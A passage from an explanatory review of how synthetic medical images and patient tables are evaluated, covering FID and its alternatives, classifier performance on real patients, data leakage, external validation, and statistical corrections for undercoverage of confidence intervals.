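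Local faults are a harder test. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) altered real brain MRI scans in known ways and calculated more than a dozen scores that need no matching reference image, including the FID. They also ran existing programs that outline tumours or blood vessels on the altered scans, and measured the results with the Dice score, which is the overlap between a program's outline and the correct one, where 1 is perfect.

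In one experiment, Deo and colleagues blurred only the borders of the tumours, which surgeons and radiotherapists need to plan treatment. At the strongest blur, the outlining program's Dice score fell from 0.948 to 0.845, but the researchers report that nearly all the similarity scores changed negligibly. Their heat map is weak evidence for this because it standardises the results across scores for each alteration. One score changed so much that all the others would look flat beside it, whether they had moved a little or not at all. The conclusion does agree with *HalluGen*, in which errors planted in small patches of brain scans barely changed the FID.

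Other alterations had quite different effects:

| Change to the real scans | FID and similar distances | Dice score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred tumour borders | Almost no change | 0.948 → 0.845 |
| Noise typical of MRI scanners | Worse | 0.907 → 0.451 |
| 45% of scans replaced with copies of training images | Better | 0.907 → 0.909 |
| Rarest of three artery patterns removed | Better | 0.907 → 0.904 |
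| Unnatural contrast between grey and white matter | Worse | 0.907 → 0.908 |

The errors in the third and fourth rows are the most worrying for medicine. About 20% of the scans showed brains without a particular connecting artery, and removing them all improved the FID. Copying training images, a form of memorisation, also improved it. The outlining program didn't help detect either error, since it can trace the vessels in each remaining scan just as well when a type of patient is missing.

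Deo and colleagues then compared actual generators on blood vessels. A GAN scored better than a VAE on several distance measures, but the outlining program did much worse on the GAN's images, with a Dice score of 0.67 against 0.86 for the VAE's. It scored 0.91 on a diffusion model's images.

These Dice scores are estimates, because a generated scan has no correct outline to compare with. The researchers trained another model to predict the Dice score from an image and its outline. That model learned from real scans and may be less accurate on synthetic ones. The diffusion model's score of 0.91 is about the same as the 0.907 for real scans, which may mean that its images are very good or that they are unusually easy to outline. The comparison also included only one generator of each type per dataset.

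### When a better score means a worse classifier

Wu and colleagues tested whether the FID predicts how useful synthetic images are for training. Their main dataset had about 101,000 photographs of the retina, of which only 3,270 showed glaucoma serious enough to refer to a specialist. They trained generators on retinal images, balanced the training set by adding 75,921 synthetic glaucoma images, and trained two classifiers on the balanced set. They tested the classifiers on real patients using the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

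They did this with ten saved versions of StyleGAN3, a GAN, from different points in its training. The FID improved from 176 for the earliest version to 17 for the last, but the later versions tended to produce worse classifiers. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, was 0.69 in the wrong direction, meaning that in about 38 of the 45 possible pairs of versions, the one with the better FID led to the lower F1 score.

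Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons: less variety in the images, too few difficult cases, and images that do not match their labels. The classifiers may also have learned to treat the generator's quirks as signs of glaucoma, because every synthetic image was labelled as glaucoma. Crude fakes might do little harm in this way, since no real photograph looks like them, but subtler ones could change how the classifiers judge images from real patients. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

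The results for diffusion models are less clear. The researchers made seven versions of one model for retinal photographs and seven of another for cross-sectional scans of the retina by varying the number of steps used to generate each image. Better scores tended to go with better performance, but the correlation was weak (a τ of 0.05 to 0.43 in the right direction) and not statistically significant. With only seven versions, τ had to reach about 0.71 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderately useful score.

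Switching to a different score made little difference. Wu and colleagues compared seven scores, which used four networks to extract features and three ways to measure distance, and found that they mostly ranked the generators in the same order. The score that used RETFound, a network trained on retinal images, had a τ for StyleGAN3 of 0.64 in the wrong direction, hardly better than the FID's.

### Do medical features help?

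One way to address the FID's weaknesses is to replace its network, which was trained on everyday photographs, with one trained on medical images. RadFID does this with RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, use no learned network. They describe each image with 464 predefined measurements, such as average brightness and several kinds of texture, and then calculate the same type of distance as the FID. An analyst can see which measurements differ between two sets of images, which is very hard to do with the features of a neural network.

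Konz and colleagues tested the scores on image translation, in which a model turns one type of scan into another, such as an MRI into a CT. They ran six translation models on four datasets and measured how well diagnostic programs performed on the translated images. The scores measure distance, so a lower score should mean better performance, and a score that tracked performance perfectly would have a correlation of −1 with it.

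| Score | Average correlation with task performance | Segmentation only, without the abdominal dataset |
|---|---|---|
| FRD | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| RadFID | −0.36 | −0.70 |
| FID | −0.17 | −0.34 |

The FRD did best overall, but its correlation of −0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in performance (0.43² ≈ 0.18). Each correlation is based on only six models. RadFID did better on segmentation (outlining organs, bones or tumours) once the researchers excluded the abdominal scans. They excluded those scans because the correlations there were low, which makes the remaining figures look better.

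The FID ranked MUNIT as the best of six models at turning spine MRIs into CTs, but its images had visibly lost bone structure. A program that outlines bone had a Dice score of only 0.10 on them, the lowest of the six. The best model, CUT, reached 0.28, and the FID ranked it second to last, while the FRD ranked it first. However, these distances can only rank generators against each other, and even CUT's images were far from usable, since the same program scored 0.95 on real CT scans.

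Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated how real 90 synthetic mammograms looked, and RadFID's medical features did not help it match their judgement. The FRD tended to be lower for the groups of images that the readers found more realistic, with a correlation of about −0.65. The FID and RadFID tended to be higher for those groups, and RadFID did worse than the FID. There were only six groups, so the correlations are uncertain. Konz and colleagues suggest that RadFID's network learned to detect small local signs of disease, which have little influence on whether a whole image looks real.

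Woodland and colleagues had reached a similar result with sixteen generators and four types of medical image. According to Nishankar and colleagues' summary of that study, networks trained on everyday photographs ranked the generators more like human experts did, while networks trained on RadImageNet gave unstable rankings. A set of features may be good for judging whether images look real but not whether they are useful for a diagnostic program, or the reverse.

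### Separate scores for separate failures

A single number cannot show whether a generator makes poor images or makes good images of too few kinds, so M3-Score reports three. Nishankar and colleagues calculate them with RadioDINO, a network trained without labels on about 1.35 million radiology images.

- **Fidelity** compares the similarity of images within each set with the similarity of images across the two sets. It is 0 if real and generated images resemble each other as much as images from the same set do.
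- **Memorisation** is the share of generated images that lie unusually close to a real image. The cut-off is the median distance from a real image to its nearest real neighbour.
- **Coverage** is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than the real image's fifth-nearest real neighbour.

They compared five sets of 500 images with 500 real brain scans, each from a different patient.

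| Set compared with the real scans | Fidelity distance | Memorisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans of other patients | 0 | 47.8% | 97.0% |
| Diffusion model trained on these brain scans | 0.073 | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Weaker generator of brain scans | 0.216 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Synthetic chest CT | 0.398 | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic retinal photographs | 0.459 | 0% | 0% |

The diffusion model shows the benefit of separate scores. Its images are fairly close to real ones, but more than 60% of the real scans have no generated image near them. (The paper's abstract attributes these figures to a set of real scans, but the table shows that they belong to the diffusion model.)

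The memorisation score is harder to interpret. The paper labels lower values as better, but real scans of other patients score 47.8%, because about half of all real images are by definition closer to a neighbour than the median distance. A perfect generator that copied no scans would score about the same. The diffusion model's 1% therefore suggests that its images are further from real scans than real scans are from each other.

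The coverage score corrects a flaw in an older measure, recall. Recall counts the real images that fall inside circles drawn around the generated images. The size of each circle depends on the distance to neighbouring generated images, so if a generator produces fewer images, they lie further apart and the circles grow. When Nishankar and colleagues deleted 80% of the diffusion model's images, recall rose from 8.6% to 30.8%. For the coverage score, the circles are drawn around real images and stay the same size, and the score fell from 38.4% to 15.2%.

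M3-Score also detects some local faults poorly. When the researchers added strong noise to tumours, its fidelity distance rose 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as when they added it to healthy areas of the same size and shape. For scores that used InceptionV3, the ratio was about 1.1. At lower noise levels, M3-Score's distance stayed at zero. Its medical network had almost no advantage when the researchers erased tumours completely, which is the more dangerous error. Every score then changed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as when they erased healthy tissue.

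Nishankar and colleagues also placed a black square of 64 by 64 pixels in the middle of each real scan. The FID of these scans was 212.7, compared with 68.4 for the diffusion model's intact images. M3-Score's fidelity distance was 0.044, lower than the diffusion model's 0.073. The researchers regard this as robustness to irrelevant artefacts, but it also means that, under M3-Score, brain scans with the middle blacked out count as closer to real scans than complete synthetic ones do. The paper doesn't compare M3-Score numerically with the FRD or test it on generators that invent or omit lesions.

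### Statistical tests for synthetic images

A distance of 0.073 does not show whether the difference could be due to chance, so M3-Score uses a permutation test. A program mixes the real and generated images, splits them at random into two groups 500 times and counts how often the random groups differ as much as the original sets did. For all four synthetic sets, the random groups never differed that much, so the test rejected the diffusion model's brain scans and the retinal photographs alike. The second set of real scans passed. With enough images, such a test will reject almost any generator, including one whose faults do not matter clinically.

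A team led by Virginia Tech has developed a tool to check whether synthetic images can stand in for patients in trials of imaging devices. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes it as a combination of statistics and computational topology, the study of shapes through properties such as connected pieces and holes. This could in principle detect structural changes that averages miss. The team tried the tool on synthetic and real mammograms in a comparison involving different radiation doses, and published the method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The announcement says the tool allowed them to assess how faithful the images were, but gives no error rates, such as how often it would pass a set of images with missing tumours. The team is discussing with the FDA how to adapt the tool for reviewing devices before and after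 they go on sale.

No test can detect a missing finding if its sample is too small. If 1% of patients have a certain finding, a random sample of 100 real images has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A generator that never produces the finding would then match the real sample in this respect. With 500 images the chance falls to 0.7%, but the sample would still contain only about five cases.

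### Distances for tables

Programs compare tables at three levels.

Column-wise distances compare real and synthetic data one variable at a time. For categories, a common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. If 1% of real patients and no synthetic patients have a disease, the frequencies differ by 0.01 for "disease" and 0.01 for "no disease", so the distance is 0.01. Software often reports this as a similarity of 0.99 out of 1, even though the disease is missing from the synthetic data. For numbers such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the real and synthetic cumulative curves, which show the share of patients at or below each value.

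Pairwise distances measure the relationship between two variables, which column-wise distances do not measure. Shuffling the pregnancy column of a real table would keep the share of pregnant patients the same but record some men as pregnant.

Joint distances compare all the columns at once. The sliced Wasserstein distance, for example, uses random weights to combine each patient's columns into a single number, then measures how far the real values would have to move, on average, to match the synthetic ones. It averages this distance over many sets of weights, so a fault that involves only a few patients or a few columns may not show up in the result.

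### A million patients and five synthetic copies

In *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*, Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) compared these distances with a check of how illness develops over a lifetime. They used the records of 908,673 people in Andalusia diagnosed with diabetes as adults. Their generator, a type of autoencoder, learned each person's sequence of visits, ages and diagnoses. They ran it five times on the same training data, changing only the random starting point, and produced 800,000 synthetic patients each time. After removing faulty records, such as patients without diabetes, they kept about 700,000 per run.

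The usual similarity scores were high. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the median was 0.99 for category frequencies, 0.98 for links between categories, 0.97 for correlations and 0.86 for numerical columns.

The researchers then counted the diagnoses per person for women and men in each five-year age band. In the real data, women have slightly more diagnoses in early adulthood, men have more from about 45 to 65, and women have more again in old age. One synthetic copy followed this pattern fairly closely. Others reproduced it with a delay, and one fluctuated in ways that made no clinical sense.

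The dynamic time warping distance from the real pattern was 0.25 for the best copy and 0.64 for the worst. Two random portions of the real data differed by about 0.01, so even the best copy was much further from the real pattern than chance would explain.

The pairwise scores did not reveal the problem. Of the five copies, the one that reproduced the lifetime pattern worst had the highest score for links between categories, at 0.971, and the one that reproduced it best scored 0.970. The joint distance did better, since it was lowest for the copy with the best lifetime pattern. In further runs with different training data, the copy with the best score for numerical columns reproduced the lifetime pattern poorly, with a distance of 0.57.

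The five copies also gave broadly similar results in a test of utility. Ortuño and colleagues trained models to predict chronic kidney disease, and those trained on synthetic patients reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on real ones, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on real data. Predicting one disease from a patient's earlier diagnoses apparently does not require the right balance between women and men at every age.

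The medians did not reflect the generator's poor results on rare diseases. Errors in prevalence were substantially larger for diagnoses that affected fewer than 5% of patients. The similarity of correlations had a median of 0.97 but ranged from 0 to 1, and the lowest values came from pairs of rare diseases. The generator often reversed the correlation in these pairs, so conditions that tend to occur together in real patients tended to occur apart in synthetic ones, or vice versa.

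## Do models trained on synthetic data work on real patients?

Models trained only on synthetic patients usually do somewhat worse on real patients than models trained on real data. Adding synthetic patients to a real training set often improves results a little, but the improvement is smaller when measured against a stronger baseline.

### Three training designs

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled scans and wants to train a diagnostic model. Researchers can use synthetic scans in three ways, and in each case they should test the model on real patients whose scans were not used in training.

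| Design | Training set in this example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 1,000 synthetic scans | Synthetic scans contain enough signs of disease to train a model without real ones |
| Replacement | 500 real and 500 synthetic scans | In this mixture, a synthetic scan is worth about as much as a real one |
| Addition | 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic scans | Synthetic scans improve on what the hospital already has |

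The synthetic-only design matters most when the real scans cannot leave the hospital. Adding synthetic scans to real ones is closest to what developers do, but it changes both the content and the size of the training set. Replacing real scans with synthetic ones keeps the size fixed.

In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used all three designs with Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. They generated 300 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, and trained a classifier on 220. It reached AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.877 on two collections of real X-rays, compared with 0.845 and 0.908 when trained on an equal number of real X-rays. For kidney stones on CT scans, the AUROC was 0.711 with synthetic training data and 0.749 with real data.

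The synthetic-trained model scored lower in all three comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so Peng and colleagues call the results comparable. They acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to show that synthetic data are as good as real data. The real baseline was also weak because it used only 220 of the roughly 224,000 X-rays in CheXpert, a public collection.

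Superficial flaws in the synthetic images had a large effect on performance. The generator put a watermark on the images and often showed more of the body than a chest X-ray should. When Peng and colleagues trained on these images without cropping them, the AUROC on the first collection fell from 0.792 to 0.643.

For the other two designs, they trained a model to predict a person's age group from an ultrasound scan of the carotid artery in the neck. The average AUROC was 0.719 with real scans only. Replacing 240 real scans with synthetic ones gave 0.729, practically the same as with real scans only. Adding synthetic scans of people aged 40 to 44 to the full real set gave 0.747. This was the best of several additions they tried, and picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate the gain.

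*Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* tested how well classifiers recognised acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, as synthetic images replaced real ones in the training set in steps of 10% until no real images remained. Accuracy and AUROC on real patients barely changed. But even the fully synthetic training set depended on real patients, because the generator had learned from their images.

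### Which baselines matter

In the addition design, a model trained on the original images alone is a weak comparison, because developers can enlarge a collection with almost no effort by rotating, shifting or cropping the real images. Training a generator is worthwhile only if adding its images improves the model more than this ordinary augmentation does.

Kua and Song (2026) made that comparison in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*. They trained four types of generator on six image datasets, including one of skin lesions and one of blood cells. Each generator trained only on the images that the classifier would also train on. They then added between 0.2 and 8 synthetic images for each real one and trained four types of classifier.

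For blood cells, two of the four generators almost always improved accuracy, and the other two made little difference. For skin lesions, three of the four classifiers mostly lost accuracy, even with the generators whose images were closest to the real ones.

Ordinary augmentation matched most of the largest gains from synthetic images when the classifiers had the same number of training steps. Adding eight synthetic images for every real one makes each pass through the training set nine times as long, so over the same number of passes the classifier gets nine times as many updates and may improve for that reason alone.

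Kua and Song also derive an upper limit on a classifier's error, and two of its terms explain when synthetic data can help. Let n be the number of real images, α the number of synthetic images per real one, and d the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. Leaving out constants, the terms are:

- the cost of training on imperfect images, 2α/(1 + α) × d
- the error from having a limited sample, 1/√((1 + α)n)

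Suppose a developer has 10,000 real images and adds 10,000 synthetic ones, so that α = 1. The second term falls from 0.010 to 0.007 and the first rises from 0 to d, so the sum falls only if d is below about 0.003. With 100 real and 100 synthetic images, the second term falls from 0.100 to 0.071, so the sum falls if d is below about 0.029. Synthetic data can therefore lower the sum by more when real data are scarce, but a generator trained on only 100 images will produce a larger d. The full formula has further terms, and it gives an upper limit on the error, not a prediction of it.

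Generators like Nano Banana learned from huge collections of outside images, so they may improve results by adding knowledge that Kua and Song's could not. Kua and Song cite work on everyday photographs in which real images retrieved from a generator's training collection matched or beat its synthetic ones.

Another useful baseline is more real data. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) compares a classifier trained on 2,000 real images of each type of injury with classifiers trained on 500 real images per type plus 1,500 produced by either ordinary augmentation or one of five generative methods. Raising the share of synthetic images did not reliably improve the results.

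Some baseline models are so poor that they are easy to improve. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, a model trained on 181 real bone scans from one small centre had an AUROC of 0.436 in internal tests, which is worse than guessing, and between 0.487 and 0.626 on four external groups of patients. The researchers report that adding synthetic scans improved performance at other sites, but the model they started from was too poor for clinical use. The largest gain that Liu and colleagues found in small tables of patient data also started from a model barely better than guessing.

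### What 160 imaging studies found

The broadest evidence is *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026), a review of 160 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2020 and September 2025, that trained diagnostic models on synthetic images. The results mostly describe older generators, since 74% of the studies used GANs and 17.5% used diffusion models.

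Models trained only on synthetic data had a median Dice score 10.2% lower than models trained on real data. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines as twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas, so two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 score 2 × 80/200 = 0.80. The review gives percentages as relative changes, so a 10.2% fall would lower a score of 0.80 to about 0.72. AUROC also tended to fall, and accuracy fell less.

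Adding synthetic images to real ones gave these median changes:

| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Precision (share of positive results that are correct) | +7.8% |
| F1 score | +5.5% |
| Sensitivity | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUROC | +4.0% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients correctly identified) | +1.5% |
| Dice score | +1.2% |

An AUROC of 0.80 would rise to about 0.83. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues suggest that outlining improves less because it needs images whose borders match their labels precisely.

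Two reviewers rated only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) as having a low risk of bias, with some concerns about 67 and high concern about 33. The weakest area was the completeness of data and statistics, where they had high concern about 49% of the studies. These ratings are uncertain, because the reviewers agreed on only 55% of them before discussing their disagreements.

More than 80% of the studies did not fully report the sample size and the uncertainty of their results, so the researchers could not combine the results in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to precise studies. They used medians instead, in which a result from 50 patients counts as much as one from 50,000, and a single study can contribute several results.

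### Could publication bias and weak baselines explain the gains?

Publication bias arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. The usual statistical checks for it need the uncertainty of each result, which most of these studies did not report. The review also excluded preprints and conference papers, where less favourable results might be easier to find.

By a rough calculation, selective publication alone could produce a gain about as large as the one in the review. Suppose that synthetic images make no difference, and that each study tests two models with an AUROC of about 0.80 on 50 sick and 50 healthy patients. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, the measured difference between them would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.045. If journals published only the studies in which synthetic images came out ahead, the median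 published gain would be 0.03, or almost 4%. With 1,000 test patients per study, the median published gain would be only about 1.2%.

Selection is less extreme than this in practice, since researchers do publish unfavourable results, including most of those for synthetic-only training. But weak baselines also inflate the measured gains. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues note that several studies had no clearly matched model trained on the original data. Their medians also compare synthetic images with the original data, so they do not show whether ordinary augmentation would have done as well. The true gain from adding synthetic images is therefore probably smaller than 4 to 8% in a typical study. It is unlikely to be zero everywhere, because some large tests at other hospitals also found gains.

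### Tables of patients

El Emam's team found that records matching no real patient barely affect prediction, so researchers have to measure the utility of synthetic tables directly. In *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026) compared 11 generators on 9 datasets. They used 33 measures: 13 for fidelity, 19 for privacy and only one for utility. To measure utility, they trained models on synthetic data, tested them on real data and calculated the macro F1 score, which gives each outcome equal weight however rare it is. In one hospital's data, the outcome was a fall, and only 1.12% of patients had one.

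No generator was best at everything, and scores differed more between datasets than between generators. Three generators that add noise to protect privacy generally did best on privacy and worse on the other measures. A diffusion model and a method based on random forests tended to do best on fidelity and utility.

Nanevski and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measures that account for most of the variation in the results. The first combination set most fidelity and utility measures against most privacy measures, as expected. The second separated utility from most of the fidelity measures. Two tests of whether an attacker could infer a patient's hidden characteristics also varied in opposite directions. Together the two combinations explained only 45% of the variation, so the measures differ in other ways too.

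The researchers also asked whether the first combination alone could guide the choice of a generator. In eight of the nine datasets, its ranking of generators was close to the ranking by median fidelity and utility score, with correlations of 0.70 to 1.00. For privacy, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The agreement on fidelity and utility is little evidence about utility, because the one utility score barely affects a median that also includes 13 fidelity scores.

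The study's datasets limit what it can show about medicine. The models predicted race in two datasets and income in a third, and the heart failure dataset was itself synthetic. Nanevski and colleagues also ran most combinations of generator and dataset only once.

### Testing on synthetic patients

Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.994 on 50 other synthetic X-rays, compared with 0.792 and 0.877 on real ones. Test images from the generator that made the training images have the same quirks and the same simplified version of a disease, so a model can do very well on them without learning to recognise the disease in real patients.

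Apartsin and Aperstein's survey of synthetic clinical conversations and messages found that most studies tested only on synthetic text. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, set aside 15% of each of their four datasets for testing, one of which consisted of about 84,000 synthetic X-rays. Their results on the three real datasets are better evidence of benefit to patients than their results on the synthetic one.

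Researchers can also test synthetic images with a model trained on real ones, to check whether it detects the intended characteristics. *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026) found that synthetic retinal photographs kept clinical information well when judged against other synthetic images, but much less well when tested with classifiers trained on real photographs. Those classifiers were an imperfect standard, because they estimated age less accurately even from real photographs that the system had only compressed and rebuilt.

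### When the generator has seen the test patients

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* lists the lack of a clean separation between training and test data as a type of data leakage. With synthetic data, this can happen even if no test patient appears in the training set. Suppose a researcher trains a generator on the records of 1,000 patients, then sets aside 200 of them for testing and trains a diagnostic model on the other 800 plus synthetic patients. Some of the synthetic patients may closely resemble the 200, so the model has in effect been trained on part of the test data. To prevent this, the researcher must set the test patients aside before training the generator.

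Oversampling, a simple form of synthetic data, often causes this error. It balances a dataset by copying patients with a rare outcome or by creating new ones with values between those of similar patients. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* describes a study that predicted lung metastases, which 212 of 9,738 thyroid cancer patients had. The researchers balanced the data before separating the test patients. The AUROC was 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling, which removes patients from the larger group instead of creating near-copies. Leakage probably explains much of the gap, although the two methods also leave the model with different amounts of data.

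*Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* raises the same objection to a study of heart disease. It also cites an experiment in which dividing MRI scans by image instead of by patient raised apparent diagnostic accuracy by 30 to 50%, because scans of the same person ended up in both the training and test sets. Researchers who train a generator should therefore divide the data by patient.

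Users of a general-purpose generator often cannot rule out leakage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Nano Banana may have been trained on public test images.

### Averages that hide a failing condition

A model that detects 90% of cases for four types of injury and 40% for a fifth has an average sensitivity of 80%, which looks acceptable even though the model misses most patients with the fifth. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* reports that performance varied substantially between types of injury.

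An average score can also hide a generator's weakness on the disease being studied. An expert rated the plausibility of Peng and colleagues' synthetic kidney scans at 4.16 out of 5 on average, but the average was 4.92 for scans without stones and 3.40 for scans with them. Many of the stones looked too round or artificial. An overall result can likewise hide poor performance in a subgroup of patients.

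### Tests at other hospitals

External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest such tests of synthetic data in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They trained a diffusion model, RoentGen-v2, on about 68,000 chest X-rays and their reports from a Boston hospital and generated 565,000 synthetic X-rays. They then trained disease classifiers on the synthetic X-rays, on 66,000 real ones from the same hospital, or on both. The table gives AUROCs averaged across diseases.

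| Test data | Real only | Synthetic only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

At the original hospital, synthetic-only training was worse than real-only training, and mixing the two brought no gain. On three of the four external datasets, both synthetic-only and mixed training were better than real-only training, a benefit that testing at one hospital would not have shown. The only external score above the 0.772 that the real-only model reached at the original hospital was 0.781 on PadChest, from a classifier trained on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards.

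Moroianu and colleagues report in their abstract that training on synthetic images first increased accuracy by 6.5%. This is the average relative rise in AUROC over the five datasets, and the average absolute rise is 0.045. They also found that after this first stage, fewer than 10,000 real X-rays were enough to match a classifier trained only on real ones. But the generator was trained on 68,000 real X-rays, so the method saves real data only for someone who receives a finished generator or its images. None of their four strategies started with real chest X-rays from other hospitals, which would have shown whether the gain depends on synthetic images or just on training on more chest X-rays.

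Gains on external data can also be large. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a study by Brugnara and colleagues in which GAN-generated lesions raised the external AUROC from 0.836 to 0.933. The baseline model was trained without augmentation, so the study does not show how much ordinary augmentation would have improved the AUROC.

A model can score very differently at a second external site. Peng and colleagues trained a model on synthetic photographs of the retina to detect retinal detachment. Its AUROC was 0.963 on a public dataset and 0.663 on a private group of patients. Synthetic training was probably not the main cause of the drop, because VisionFM, a model designed for eye images, fell from 0.937 to 0.628 on the same data. In the pneumonia test, the lower score came from a collection that included children, while the synthetic X-rays showed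 only adults.

Peng and colleagues also found that, for pneumonia and kidney stones, the model trained on synthetic images was better calibrated than the one trained on real images. In other tasks, models trained only on synthetic images generally overestimated risk, which could send healthy patients for unnecessary tests even where the AUROC was similar.

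## Can statistical findings from synthetic data be trusted?

Researchers can test a prediction model on real patients it has not seen, but they can't check a statistical finding, such as a drug's effect on the death rate, in the same way because nobody knows the true value for the whole population. They estimate that value from a sample and report the uncertainty, usually as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times, 95% of these intervals should contain the true value.

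Synthetic data can be good enough for prediction and still give confidence intervals that are much too narrow. Analysts can trust the intervals only after allowing for the generator's own error, and the usual correction often falls short with neural generators. Few studies check for this problem. Only 29 of the 115 studies that Miletic and Sariyar reviewed used inferential tests. In *Can I trust my fake data*, Vallevik, Babic and colleagues (2024) counted 616 quality measures in 94 articles on synthetic health tables, and more than 80% of the measures concerned statistical similarity or performance in later tasks.

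### Why more synthetic patients do not mean more certainty

Suppose a hospital wants to share data on blood pressure, which has a standard deviation s among its patients. Two errors affect the average an outside analyst calculates.

1. The hospital has n real patients. Their average differs by chance from the population's, with a variance of s²/n. A generator fitted to these patients reproduces their average, including the chance error.
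2. The analyst receives m synthetic patients. Their average differs by chance from the generator's, with a variance of s²/m.

The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to s²(1/n + 1/m). An analyst who treats the synthetic records as real patients reports a variance of only s²/m. The true standard error is therefore √(1 + m/n) times the reported one.

With n = 500 and m = 5,000, this factor is √11, or about 3.3. If s is 20 mmHg, the analyst reports a standard error of 0.28 mmHg when the true one is 0.94 mmHg. The reported 95% interval extends 1.96 reported standard errors, or 0.59 true standard errors, on each side of the estimate, so it contains the true average about 45% of the time. A significance test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 55% of the time.

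Generating more synthetic patients makes the overconfidence worse, because the reported error shrinks towards zero while the true error cannot fall below 0.89 mmHg, the error from having only 500 real patients. Even with equal numbers of real and synthetic patients, a "95%" interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time.

The simplest correction, which Raab and colleagues proposed in 2016, is to multiply the reported standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic records and n is the number of real records used to generate them. The analyst can do this only if the hospital discloses n.

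Gutsche, Salameh and colleagues (2025) overlooked this problem in *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?* They planned a hypothetical trial of 150 patients with chronic hives, fitted a tree-based generator to 38 patients from a registry and generated 150 synthetic patients. Because five variables did not differ significantly between the synthetic and real data, they concluded that a trial could enrol 75% fewer patients with equivalent statistical power. According to the formula, an average from these 150 synthetic patients is about as precise as one from 30 real patients, and so less precise than one from the original 38. An analyst who treated them as 150 real patients would get "95%" intervals that contain the true average about 62% of the time.

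The comparison was also weak evidence of similarity, since small samples often fail to reveal real differences. The study did not estimate a treatment effect, and three of its authors co-founded a company that develops generative algorithms. The same arithmetic applies to any small group of patients that a developer inflates with generated records.

### Why neural generators can do worse

The formula assumes a well-specified generator, meaning one that can represent the true distribution and learns it as efficiently as a standard statistical model would. A generator that fits a bell-shaped distribution to a skewed laboratory value adds a bias that the formula does not account for.

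Training a neural generator balances errors to match the data well overall, but this balance may be poor for the particular average or drug effect an analyst wants to estimate. The resulting error can also shrink more slowly than usual as the number of real patients grows.

In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) measured these effects on simulated patients with an age, a disease stage, a biomarker, a therapy and a record of whether they died. They drew samples of 50 to 5,000 patients, trained several generators on each sample and generated the same number of synthetic patients, repeating this 200 times for each sample size. With real data, 100 times as many patients should cut the standard error to a tenth. In data from CTGAN, one of the generators, the standard error for the share of patients receiving the therapy fell only to about 40%.

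CTGAN also nearly erased some relationships. Even when it was trained on 5,000 patients, its data understated the effect of age on death by 98%. The researchers had tuned CTGAN to match the distribution of each variable separately, which gives little weight to the links between variables.

They then used a US census dataset, which is large enough to serve as a population with known values, though it is not medical. They drew 200 samples of 5,000 people and trained two programs on each sample, CTGAN and Synthpop, the second of which generates one variable at a time. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time actually did.

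| Quantity | Real data | Synthpop | Synthpop, corrected | CTGAN | CTGAN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 95.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Effect of age on income | 98.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

For average age, Synthpop's 83.5% coverage is almost exactly what the formula predicts, and the correction solves the problem. The correction barely helps with CTGAN because it multiplies the reported standard error by only 1.4, while the true standard error was about 16 times the reported one. Synthpop's intervals for the effect of age on income also remained too narrow, so statistical generators are not always safe.

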